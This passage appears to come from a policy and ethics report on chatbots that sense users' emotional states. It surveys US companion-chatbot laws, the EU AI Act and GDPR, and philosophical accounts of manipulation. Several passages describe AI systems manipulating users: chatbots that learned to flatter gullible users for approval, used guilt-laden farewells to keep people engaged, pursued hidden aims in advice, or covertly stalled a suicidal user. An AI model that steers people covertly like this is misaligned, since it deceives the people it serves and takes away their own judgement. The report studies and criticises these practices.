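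People's opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations (53%) with the sensing on, compared with 12 of 46 (26%) with it off. Before people knew about the sensing, they also rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when the sensing was on.

Rosenberg's thermostat comparison would predict this pattern, but the study is too small to settle much. The average extra shift was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.07. The result also doesn't show that the chatbot identified anyone's feelings correctly. Turning the sensing off removed both the data and the instructions to adapt, so either could have made the difference. The chatbot also argued more bluntly with the sensing on, when 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with it off. Giving the chatbot another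 person's heart rate would have shown whether accurate readings mattered.

The participants were also discussing everyday opinions and had not been selected for being distressed. The study therefore concerns small changes in arousal during an argument, which are very different from depression or a gambling compulsion.

After people were told about the sensing, they rated the chatbot as much less persuasive, though the researchers could not tell whether this was because of the disclosure or because the ratings came later in the session. They found no clear sign that the sensing then had less influence on people's opinions, but with only 24 participants they could easily have missed a reduction. One participant knew by then that the chatbot was using the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

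## Laws that require distress detection and laws that forbid manipulation

The people in the virtual-reality study learned that a chatbot was using their heart rate because the researchers told them. For commercial chatbots, the law determines whether companies must tell users about such monitoring and what else they may do with an estimate of a user's state. American states have mostly required chatbot operators to look for suicidal users and refer them to a helpline. The European Union has banned certain kinds of manipulation and restricted the use of sensitive data. Under both approaches, a company may still be able to time a sales offer by how lonely a customer seems.

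### Duties to detect in New York and California

New York's law took effect first, on 5 November 2025. It covers chatbots that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personal conversations (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). Under its main section, *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025), operators may not offer such a chatbot without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what users express, and for referring those users to a crisis service. Operators must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from an operator that breaks the law, but operators do not have to report anything, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

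The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which has applied since 1 January 2026, likewise requires a protocol and a referral to a crisis service, and it requires operators to publish the details on their websites. The law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, such as meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, therefore expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

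From July 2027, California's operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report that describes their protocols and gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year. The report may contain "only" this information and nothing that identifies a user. The privacy rule is sensible, but the word "only" also excludes results, a weakness shared by Facebook's count of police visits. In *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, Oduro (2026) recommends that states collect counts of false positives and missed cases, which would show how well the detectors work.

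Neither law restricts what else an operator may do with what it detects about a user's state. If Anna tells a chatbot that she wants to die, the operator has to show her a helpline. It could also store the fact that she was suicidal and use it to choose her advertisements without breaking either law. Other laws might stop it, but the FTC's order against BetterHelp, for instance, depended partly on privacy promises that the company had broken.

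### Limits on manipulative engagement

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require operators to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Most of the newer ones also limit how chatbots may keep users engaged, but mainly when the user is under 18. That autumn, California and New York passed two further laws that strengthen their rules for children.

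| Law | In force from | What operators report | Whom the limits on manipulative engagement protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | 5 November 2025 | Nothing | Nobody |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Referrals and protocols, yearly from July 2027 | Nobody |
| Hawaii, SB 3001 | 14 July 2026 | Referrals and protocols, yearly from 2028 | Minors |
| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Referrals and protocols, on their own websites | Minors |
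| California, Adam's Law | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | A child safety policy, plus independent audits | Minors |
| New York, 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Nothing | Minors, and adults whose age the operator has not checked |

Washington's law is the most specific about technique. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", which it defines as those that cause a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Its eight examples include excessive praise meant to create attachment, encouraging a child to keep secrets from parents, and presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going.

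Another example is pretending to feel distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave. That describes the pleading farewells in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment well, but not the hint that the chatbot had "one more thing" to share, which kept people longest and expressed no distress. A prosecutor could perhaps treat the hint as a statement meant to discourage breaks, which is also on the list. Oregon has a similar rule, in a law that *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) dates to 31 March, a week after Washington's. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), the chatbot may not produce a message that "simulates emotional distress" if a minor wants to end a conversation.

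Hawaii's wording would cover the hint more easily, because the Hawaii State Legislature's *S.B. No. 3001* (2026) forbids any output that discourages a minor from disengaging, whatever emotion it uses. It also bans points or similar rewards given at unpredictable intervals if the operator intends them to increase engagement. But the law covers only chatbots that, among other features, ask users unprompted questions about their emotions. A chatbot that inferred a user's mood without asking about it could fall outside the law.

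Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI. From July 2027 it will require operators either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. According to Eichen and Leong, its default settings turn off notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations. If an operator decides that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. A child like Amara, whose father is violent, would be safer with the crisis line, and the law allows the operator to choose that option.

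According to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), the law also requires operators to submit to independent audits of how they protect children, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. Facebook and OpenAI have not offered such audits. The attorney general can obtain an audit report for cause but has to keep it confidential, so parents will have to trust that somebody competent has read it.

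These laws do little for adults. Oduro, of the research institute Data & Society, objects that chatbots can deepen dependence or escalate distress at any age. She also doubts the value of telling people that they are talking to software, because the users her colleagues interviewed already knew. The case for starting with children is that they have less experience of sales tactics and that legislators can restrict children's choices without treating adults as incompetent. Neither reason explains why adults should lack protection from an influence they cannot see.

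### What an operator may do with a detected state

An earlier draft of Hawaii's law, *SB3001 SD2* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026), was much broader. It would have barred operators from using anyone's personal data for targeted advertising and from profiling users "for engagement optimization or behavioral manipulation". Both bans covered adults, and neither is in the version the governor signed.

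Utah's 2025 law, HB 452, restricts advertising, but only for chatbots that offer something like therapy. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, class it as limiting both advertisements within conversations and the sharing of conversations for advertising. A company may not use what a person types to decide which product to advertise to them. The law exempts advertisements for the chatbot itself, so the company may still use what a person types about their distress to sell them a subscription.

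Adam's Law limits targeted advertising to children. New York's new law comes closest to directly regulating how chatbots use what they detect about a user's state. The governor signed it on 28 October 2026, and Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, counts a dozen kinds of forbidden feature. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) includes among them the use of information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal matters that the chatbot acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session.

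The time limit would stop a chatbot from bringing up on Tuesday a heartbreak that a teenager mentioned on Monday, just to keep them talking. It would also appear to stop OpenAI's safety summaries, the notes that let ChatGPT connect a suicidal message on Monday with a question about medicines on Thursday. The section has no exception for safety. An operator could argue that the new law leaves in place the 2025 duty to detect and address suicidal thoughts, and that remembering the earlier message is part of a reasonable effort to meet it. The attorney general can write rules under the law, and would do well to settle whether such notes are allowed before a cautious company deletes them.

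Within 12 hours and a single session, the clause does not limit the purpose. A chatbot could detect that a 15-year-old is miserable at eight o'clock and use that information for a sales offer at nine, unless another part of the law forbade the offer. The clause also concerns features that operate during a chatbot conversation, so it may not cover an advertisement the same company shows the teenager elsewhere.

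The same law requires operators to use information collected for an age check only for that check, then delete it immediately unless another law requires them to keep it. Legislators could have written a similar rule for signs of distress, with a longer storage period where safety requires it.

### The AI Act's two bans on manipulation

The EU's AI Act addresses manipulation directly, with two bans that protect adults as well as children. They have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But each ban has several conditions, and a regulator would have to prove all of them.

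Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also cause the person to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

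The words "or effect" matter for systems that learn. Williams and colleagues' chatbot began encouraging gullible users because it was rewarded for their approval, though nobody had told it to. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques in this way and that the ban may still apply. Under the Act, as under this report's working definition, manipulation therefore does not depend solely on what someone at the company intended.

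The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and under the guidelines regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how it builds up and how vulnerable the victims are. Requiring significant harm keeps ordinary advertising outside a law with very large fines. It also excludes most steering meant to protect people, even when the steering is hidden. One example in the guidelines is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may feel stress and discomfort as they quit, but the Commission does not regard that as significant harm. The Act therefore contains no general ban on bypassing a person's judgement for their own good.

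Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Like the first ban, it requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require a manipulative or deceptive technique. The list covers groups better than passing states such as a low mood. Long-lasting depression might count as a disability, but a terrible week after a quarrel would not. The guidelines include some temporary situations, such as unemployment or serious debt, but specifically exclude loneliness because anyone may experience it. According to the guidelines, exploiting loneliness could still fall under the first ban.

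The Commission's reading is more practical because a company can more easily avoid exploiting people in debt than people in any kind of bad mood. But it excludes the condition that a companion chatbot can most easily detect and that the company running it has the most obvious reason to exploit.

### Emotions in a face and emotions in a sentence

A third ban, in Article 5(1)(f), covers detection itself. It prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the guidelines, the exception is narrow and does not allow employers to monitor staff's general stress levels in the name of health, or to use a system that detects burnout or depression at work. A wish to help therefore does not justify monitoring people who can hardly refuse it. A call centre may not track its employees' emotions by voice, but this ban does not prevent it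 from tracking its customers' emotions that way.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Article 50 also requires whoever uses such a system to inform the people exposed to it. It separately requires that chatbots be identified as AI unless this is obvious.

All of this depends on the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, which is one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Such data come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The ban for work and education does not repeat the word "biometric", but the Commission reads it as having the same limit. Under its guidelines, the ban covers inferring emotion from how someone types but not from written text, because text is not biometric data.

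Under this interpretation, a program that reads Anna's message that nobody would notice if she disappeared is not an emotion recognition system, but one that infers her mood from the pauses between her keystrokes is. The headset in Wei and colleagues' experiment would probably count too, since it used heart rate and pupil size to infer a person's state. ChatGPT's detection of distress in written messages would not count, so Article 50 does not require OpenAI to tell users about it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the ban for work and education more broadly. It would have more difficulty reading the notice duty broadly, because the definition of an emotion recognition system applies directly to that duty.

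The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by citing doubts about whether such systems work, since their reliability is limited and people express emotion differently across cultures and situations. Barrett and colleagues' review supports those doubts about facial expressions. But this means the strictest rules apply to the weaker signals, such as Anna's face, which would be less useful than her words to a company that wanted to exploit her.

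A bill that California's legislature passed in 2026 avoids this gap. It would ban workplace surveillance tools that use AI to infer employees' emotional states, unless the employer uses them for safety. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that the ban on inferring emotions is not limited to biometric data. The bill was still awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September.

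The amendments to the AI Act that the European Parliament and Council agreed in May 2026 did not change this definition or the two bans on manipulation. They postponed the high-risk duties, including those for emotion recognition, from August 2026 to December 2027, and added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The duty to tell people about emotion recognition began to apply in August 2026.

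### Purpose limitation and sensitive data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fills part of the gap because it covers any information about an identifiable person, including what a company infers about their state, whether from their face or their words. The rules are stricter for health data, which a company generally may not process without explicit consent or another specific legal ground.

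The Court of Justice has interpreted these categories broadly. In 2024 it held that a customer's online order for medicines sold only in pharmacies reveals health data, even if no prescription is needed and the customer might be buying for someone else. In an earlier case about Facebook, it held that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct. A label marking Anna as depressed should therefore count as health data even if the detector is wrong. It is much less clear whether the label "lonely" does. Loneliness can damage health, but it is not an illness, and almost everyone has been lonely at some point.

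Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company must specify its purposes when it collects personal data. To judge whether a later use is compatible with them, it must consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context of collection, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards exist. Nearly every one of these factors would weigh against using a suicide detector's output to sell cosmetics. The rule also applies within a single company, so it can cover a change of purpose even if the data never leave the server.

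The easiest way for a company to get round the rule is to announce both purposes at the start. It could state in its privacy notice that it analyses conversations "to keep you safe and to personalise offers". European regulators advised in 2013 that a phrase such as "improving users' experience" is too vague to count as a specific purpose, but a company can write a more precise one. It would still need a legal ground for each use and would have to treat people fairly. The Sky Betting litigation, under British rules derived from the same European law, suggests that if the company relied on consent, courts might pay little attention to the state someone was in when they clicked "accept".

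The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter. Even with a user's consent, online platforms may not show advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, including health data. They also may not show minors advertisements based on any profiling. These rules protect a depressed user of a social network fairly well, if the platform admits that what it has inferred about the user concerns health. But they cover only services that publish what users post, so they don't cover private conversations with a chatbot.

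The Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with addictive design, manipulative interfaces and unfair personalisation, including personalisation that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. It would address the problem more directly than anything in the AI Act. The Commission's programme for 2026 scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of the year. The Parliament and Council would then have to agree on a text, so companies do not yet have to comply with it.

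### A lonely user and a subscription

The following hypothetical case is manipulation under the working definition. Anna uses the free version of a companion chatbot. One evening she writes that nobody has called her all week. The software labels her lonely, and a minute later the chatbot offers her unlimited conversations for €15 a month, because the software has detected that lonely people accept this offer more often. She subscribes, though she would have refused on a better day, and she doesn't know that the label exists.

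In the American states, the result depends mainly on her age and on how the chatbot words the offer.

| Law | If Anna is an adult | If she is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025, and California, SB 243 | Allowed, because she has not mentioned suicide or self-harm | Allowed |
| Hawaii | Allowed | Allowed, unless the offer discourages her from leaving |
| Washington | Allowed | Forbidden if the chatbot presents payment as necessary to keep their relationship, and open to argument otherwise |
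| New York, 2026 | Allowed once the operator has checked her age | Forbidden if it makes an emotional appeal or uses loneliness detected in an earlier session |

Utah's restrictions would apply only if the product were a mental health chatbot, and even then the state's exception for a company's own product would permit the offer. Adam's Law would make it harder to use an earlier conversation with a child, because the chatbot's memory would be off by default.

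The AI Act's second ban does not cover Anna's case, because the Commission does not count loneliness as a listed vulnerability. The first ban might cover it. A regulator could argue that the hidden timing is a manipulative technique and that it appreciably impaired her decision. The company would reply that she saw the price and knew what she was buying. Even if the regulator won that argument, €15 a month is €180 a year, which is probably not significant harm to someone with a job. If 50,000 lonely people subscribed for the same reason, the company would earn €9 million a year from them. The first ban mentions harm to a group, so a regulator could try to add the losses together, but many small losses might not be enough. The case would be much stronger if the chatbot kept selling her upgrades while encouraging her to drop her friends.

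She would get no notice that the software had inferred her mood, because it used her words. Article 50 would require notice if the software had analysed her tone of voice. The Digital Services Act would not apply either. Even if a chatbot counts as an online platform, that law defines an advertisement as something a platform is paid to show, and here the company is promoting its own product.

The GDPR gives Anna a better case, especially if the company built the loneliness detector for safety. Using it to sell her a subscription would then be a different purpose, and probably an incompatible one. If the company had openly built the detector for marketing, she would have to argue that the use was unfair, or that the loneliness label was health data and the company lacked explicit consent to use it.

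The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, an older consumer law, may fit Anna's situation best. It restricts traders from knowingly exploiting a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Anna would have to show that a lonely week was that serious and that the pressure affected her choice. But the company would struggle to deny knowing about her loneliness, since its software recorded it a minute before making the offer. The GDPR entitles her to a copy of her personal data, which should include that record, but she would first have to suspect that it existed.

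## Whether hidden steering for a person's own good is manipulation

The AI Act's ban on manipulation does not cover the European Commission's example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help smokers quit. But the chatbot may still be manipulating them, and philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. An experiment with a vibrating wristband is useful for comparing their views because the wristband's designers wanted to help, the wearers did not know what it was doing, and the results give some idea of whether it would work if they knew.

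### A false heartbeat

Jean Costa and colleagues at Cornell University published the experiment in 2016. Their device, EmotionCheck, taps the wrist gently, like a pulse. They made 67 people nervous with a public speaking task, measured their anxiety with a questionnaire and compared four groups. One group felt no taps. Another felt 60 taps a minute, which the researchers described only as vibrations. A third felt the same taps, but the researchers said they were the person's own heartbeat. The last group felt taps at their real heart rate.

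The people who mistook the slow taps for their own pulse stayed calmer than everyone else. The effect size was 0.38, a little over a third of the normal spread between individuals. The group that knew the taps only as vibrations did not get this benefit, although the device tapped their wrists in the same way, so the false belief seems to have made the difference.

But each group had only about 17 people, and research on a similar wristband called Doppel suggests the opposite. PsyPost describes an experiment in which 50 people wore a Doppel while they prepared a speech. The researchers told all of them that it monitored blood pressure. Those who felt a slow pulse became less anxious than those whose device was off, though nobody had called it a heartbeat. They may have taken it for their own pulse without thinking, or a slow rhythm may be calming by itself. But *Wearables in ADHD* reports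 a longer trial in which 49 young adults wore a Doppel for eight weeks, and those whose vibrations followed their heart rate did no better than those who felt a fixed pattern.

If such devices work without the false belief, their makers can tell customers the truth, and most of the ethical problem disappears. Costa's results suggest the harder case, in which telling them the truth would spoil the effect.

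In a later experiment by Costa, 72 people took maths tests under pressure. A slow pulse made them less anxious and improved their scores, while a fast one did the opposite. Whoever controls the rhythm can calm a nervous student or, for a different purpose, a customer nervous about a price.

### Four accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses to steer their decisions "towards the manipulator's ends". EmotionCheck's influence is hidden, because the wearer feels the taps but does not know that they are not her real pulse. It also exploits a weakness, since people are poor at telling their own pulse from an imitation. It is less clear that it steers her decisions towards the manipulator's ends, because feeling calmer during a speech is not a decision, and she wanted to be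 calm anyway.

Costa told The Cornell Daily Sun (*Cornell Researchers Create Mental Health Personal Aid*, 2018) that a more ambitious version of the device might one day predict when and where people will feel anxious and calm them before they realise they are stressed. Suppose Anna becomes anxious before every meeting with a particular manager. Normally she would notice this after a few weeks, wonder why, and perhaps ask to change teams. If the device calms her before she notices, she may stay in a job she ought to leave. This version influences her decision by removing a feeling she could have learned from, and it fits Susser and colleagues' definition much better than a slow pulse during a speech does.

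Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, defined it in a 1996 paper as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. EmotionCheck is manipulation on this definition because it gives the wearer a false belief about their heart, even if the speech is nothing to fear and the wearer's emotion therefore becomes more suitable.

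Noggle's 2025 theory treats manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake. This is usually hard to show in a suspected case, but the comparison between Costa's groups provides useful evidence. If the slow taps calm only people who are mistaken about them, the device operates by inducing a mistake. However, *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do, and nervous speakers are already inclined to calm down.

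The mistake could also be dangerous outside the laboratory. Someone whose heart is beating 150 times a minute may need a doctor, but she may not call one if she believes it is beating 60 times. *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency* (Parrotta et al.) found that playing false heartbeat sounds before electric shocks changed both people's perception of pain and their actual heart rate.

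Michael Klenk holds that manipulators are careless about whether their method reveals reasons to the person they influence. His account doesn't require a mistake or secrecy. Costa's team chose slow taps because they expected them to calm people, and the taps gave the wearer no good reason to think that the speech would go well. By Klenk's standard this is manipulation, and would be even if the researchers had said nothing false. The account also fits the bandit algorithm in the first section, whose choices don't depend on whether it has given anyone a good reason. Taken literally, though, it would also count soft music in a dentist's waiting room as manipulation.

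A device that reported the wearer's true pulse would do better on this account, since it would give her accurate information. Kim, Whitmore and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Emotional Effects of Enhanced Interoception via Heartbeat-Synchronized Haptic Feedback*, call EmotionCheck's signal deceptive and tested true-pulse feedback on 30 people watching frightening and funny film clips. It seemed to make the frightening clips less upsetting, but the result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so there is little evidence so far that accurate feedback works.

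Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who helped develop the idea of nudging, considers influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. EmotionCheck is meant to work without reflection. Costa explained that people can concentrate on their task while "in the back of their mind, the technology can still act on them". But someone who has read how the device works and straps it on before an interview has made a reflective choice. The word "sufficiently" leaves open whether that one choice can cover the hours of unreflective influence that follow. Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday idea of manipulation, but he thinks an approximate one is enough for the legal right he proposes against certain forms of it.

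The table applies the four accounts to the wristband as Costa tested it and to the same wristband on an informed customer.

| Account | The wearer believes the slow taps are her pulse | The wearer knows the taps are artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Doubtful, because it is hidden but steers a feeling, not a decision | Not manipulation |
| Noggle | Manipulation, because it works through a false belief | Not manipulation, if calm suits the situation |
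| Klenk | Manipulation | Perhaps still manipulation |
| Sunstein | Manipulation | Probably not, since she thought about it beforehand |

The wristband in the middle column counts as manipulation under the working definition, because it exploits, without people's knowledge, a weakness in how they judge their own state.

The same questions have different answers for different kinds of hidden steering by chatbots. The chatbot in the first section that secretly steered Anna away from resigning is a clearer case of manipulation than the wristband, because it influenced a decision, gave her a distorted picture and chose its points for their effect. Silent rerouting like ChatGPT's isn't manipulation if the new model gives the user a fuller and more accurate answer, with better reasons, that helps her judge for herself. She may still have good grounds to object to the covert influence. EmoGuard,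 the hidden adviser to chatbot characters, could be manipulative or not, depending on its advice.

### Whether good intentions change the answer

Some philosophers define manipulation partly in terms of the person's interests. Anne Barnhill holds that manipulation makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically not in their self-interest. By this definition, a wristband that reliably helped its wearers would not be manipulative. Massimo Renzo disagrees because he thinks manipulation can also lead someone to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

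Renzo's view is more useful for judging wellbeing monitoring. If one app hid the cancel button to keep people in a pension plan and another hid it to keep them subscribed to beauty boxes, it would be odd to call only the second manipulative, because both sets of customers know equally little about what is happening to them. Barnhill's definition would also make it hard to identify manipulation without first establishing what is good for the person, and the company doing the steering will usually have its own view of that.

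Steering can be manipulation and still be the right thing to do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Few people would condemn him, but most would think it better if he had found an honest way to help. Philosophers call an act like his pro tanto wrong, meaning there is always a moral reason against it, which stronger reasons can outweigh.

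Susser and colleagues argue that the deeper harm of manipulation is to people's autonomy, their ability to make decisions they can recognise as their own, so manipulation can be wrong even without a bad outcome. Irving's tactic is a difficult case for them because it helps Tonya carry out a decision she had already made. But it does so by interfering with her present choice, which could be why an honest method would be better.

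If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, whether it is justified depends largely on whether an honest method is available. An honest alternative to EmotionCheck may be a device that taps out a slow breathing rhythm on the abdomen for the wearer to follow deliberately. In an experiment with 97 people, it reduced anxiety with an effect size of 0.33, close to EmotionCheck's 0.38. The two experiments used different stressful tasks, so the difference may not be meaningful. For someone sitting at home before an interview, the breathing device seems to be enough, and it doesn't deceive the wearer. The false pulse is easier to justify in the middle of a presentation, when it is hard to attend to anything else. People in the breathing experiment found the rhythm harder to follow while they were working on a stressful task.

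A stricter view is that manipulation is wrong whatever it achieves, as Immanuel Kant thought about lying. This implies that an interrogator is wrong to manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, which few philosophers accept. At the other extreme, Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because people constantly use it to put each other at ease and smooth over awkward moments. He is probably right about a friend who changes the subject when you look upset. But your friend knows you and will notice if it goes badly, whereas a company may be doing it to millions of people based on a wellbeing score.

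In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) also ask whether an influence is manipulation before asking whether it is wrong. The second answer depends on who benefits, how vulnerable the person is, how unequal the power is and whether the result can be undone. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful or meant to promote the user's wellbeing. The researchers then applied existing automated tests for manipulation, but the results did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. An auditor who finds manipulative tactics in a chatbot's logs therefore learns little about how much they influenced anyone.

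### The case for hiding help in a crisis

Hidden steering is easiest to defend when someone may be about to die. Suppose Anna tells a chatbot at two in the morning that she has decided to kill herself. The chatbot asks about her sister, then about the dog, and keeps finding reasons for one more message until it is light. Each question seems sincere, but the chatbot chose it to use up time.

A paternalist, someone who would override a person's choices for her own good, can defend a chatbot that secretly keeps Anna talking to delay a suicide attempt. We normally let people make their own mistakes because they know their own interests best. In a suicidal crisis this is often untrue, and Anna herself may say so next week. Death is permanent, while the deception lasts one night of conversation. If the chatbot told her it was trying to delay her, she might close the window, so the paternalist concludes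 that it should not tell her.

The fact that a chatbot cannot avoid influencing Anna does not justify every deliberate influence, and if it is right to stall her, that is because her life is at stake. The paternalist might argue that because every possible reply would influence her, the chatbot may as well choose a helpful influence. Defenders of nudges make a similar point about cafeterias, which have to put some food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a crowded subway car. The passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to shove a rival candidate out of the door.

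That reason is strong, but the argument for secrecy has to rest on what secrecy adds. Take 1,000 people whom a detector has flagged as suicidal. If 12% of the flags are correct, as in the earlier example, 120 of these people are at risk and 880 are not. Suppose that a chatbot that explains what it is doing prevents 30 suicide attempts, and one that hides it prevents 33. Then:

benefit of steering = 30 attempts prevented

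extra benefit of hiding it = 33 − 30 = 3 attempts prevented

Preventing three attempts still matters a great deal, and many people would accept some covert steering of 880 others to do it. But a company defending secrecy can't count all 33 attempts in its favor, because it could have prevented 30 of them openly. These numbers are invented, and the real difference is unknown. Openness might even prevent more attempts than secrecy, if it leads some people to trust the chatbot more.

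The main reply to the paternalist concerns who decides that Anna's judgement is impaired. The example stipulates that it is, but in practice the operator decides, using a detector that is usually wrong, and Anna cannot contest a decision she does not know about. A company could also easily extend the description "not in a fit state to decide" from a woman who wants to die tonight to someone who is tired, newly in love, or angry enough to cancel a subscription. The company would then profit from its own judgement that the customer should not act on her wishes.

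Societies allow others to override the judgement of people in crisis, often much more forcefully than any chatbot could. In England, doctors can have a patient detained in a psychiatric hospital. But the patient knows she is in hospital, and the hospital must tell her which law it is using and how to appeal to a tribunal. The paternalist can fairly answer that there is no time for a tribunal at two in the morning. That justifies acting before anyone has checked the decision, but not preventing anyone from checking it a week later.

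### Announcing a policy and announcing each act

One proposed test for hidden steering is the publicity condition. Richard Thaler and Sunstein, adapting a version from the philosopher John Rawls, argue that governments should not adopt a policy they would be unable or unwilling to defend in public.

A policy can survive being made public by remaining acceptable or by remaining effective. If a retailer announced, "We send you our best offers when you are feeling low," customers would be outraged, though the offers might still work on some of them. If the makers of EmotionCheck announced, "Our wristband will make your pulse seem slower than it is," plenty of nervous people would happily buy one, but it might no longer work. The publicity condition is good at exposing policies like the retailer's. It is less help with the wristband, because people who chose to buy it have not been wronged, yet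 telling them the truth at the wrong moment could defeat its purpose.

A company may be able to solve this by disclosing a policy in advance, such as "this device sometimes gives you a slow, artificial pulse", without disclosing each act, such as "the pulse you feel now is artificial". Costa thought that people get the impression of feeling their own pulse when they are "not really thinking about it". If he is right, a customer who read the explanation on Monday might still feel calmer on Thursday, when she is thinking about her speech. His experiment did not test this. Researchers have compared ordinary nudges with and without disclosure, but findings from settings such as cafeterias are a poor guide to what would happen in a suicidal crisis.

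Patients in placebo trials consent to having information hidden from them. They agree that they may get a placebo and won't learn until later which pill they took, so the concealment covers one specified thing, for a limited time and a purpose they know. A chatbot's operator could ask a user for similar consent while she is well: "If you seem suicidal, may the chatbot try to keep you talking without saying so?" If she agrees, a chatbot that later stalls her in a crisis is following her own instructions.

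However, disclosing only the policy makes a user wonder about every reply, including the sincere ones, because she knows the chatbot sometimes steers people secretly. If it tells her each time it steers her, she can trust its other replies. A vague policy is worse, since "we may adapt answers to support your wellbeing" would cover both the stalling chatbot and one that talks her out of resigning. OpenAI announced its rerouting in advance, but users were still angry when they later noticed it.

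Many designers do not disclose even this much. Akhtar (2026), in *Reflective Computing*, reviewed 134 interactive systems from the past thirty years and found that 56 of the papers describing them did not mention the inner states the systems collect. Akhtar picked the systems as notable examples, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. But readers expect a research paper to explain how a system works, so a company's customers are likely to learn less.

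The operator can also disclose an act after it is over. On the evening after a speech, EmotionCheck could show its wearer a chart of her real heart rate and the false one. The truth could no longer spoil the speech, and if the chart made her angry she could stop wearing the device. A chatbot could tell Anna the following week that it had judged her to be in danger and had tried to keep her talking. Even then, disclosure might harm a few people, and a clinician could advise waiting longer. The 880 people whom the detector had flagged by mistake would have their first chance to report the error.

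## Design constraints and how well they hold

A service that estimates people's moods needs several constraints working together, because a safeguard against hidden help can still leave the company free to reuse its data or change its objective. If a chatbot secretly stalled a user named Anna during a crisis and told her a week later, she could object to the deception, but the company could still use the flag that marked her as in crisis to sell her a subscription. The main candidates for these constraints are separation of purposes, transparency, consent given in advance, limits on intervention and outside audit.

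### Separation of purposes

A company that separates purposes keeps its estimates of users' wellbeing in their own database, with their own access keys. Software deletes each estimate after its expiry date. The programs that rank posts, set prices and choose advertisements don't have permission to read the database, and a log records every attempt. If the chatbot flags a user and the ad software later looks up her account, it gets her country, language and plan, but not the flag.

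Restricting access to the flag is not enough if other data reveals it. When the chatbot shows Anna a helpline, the general activity log may record "helpline shown", and an ad model trained on that log can learn from the entry almost as easily as from the flag. The safety system therefore has to keep its interventions out of the general log. Access to any model trained on the estimates has to be restricted too, because deleting data does not remove what a model has learned from it, as the Loris case showed.

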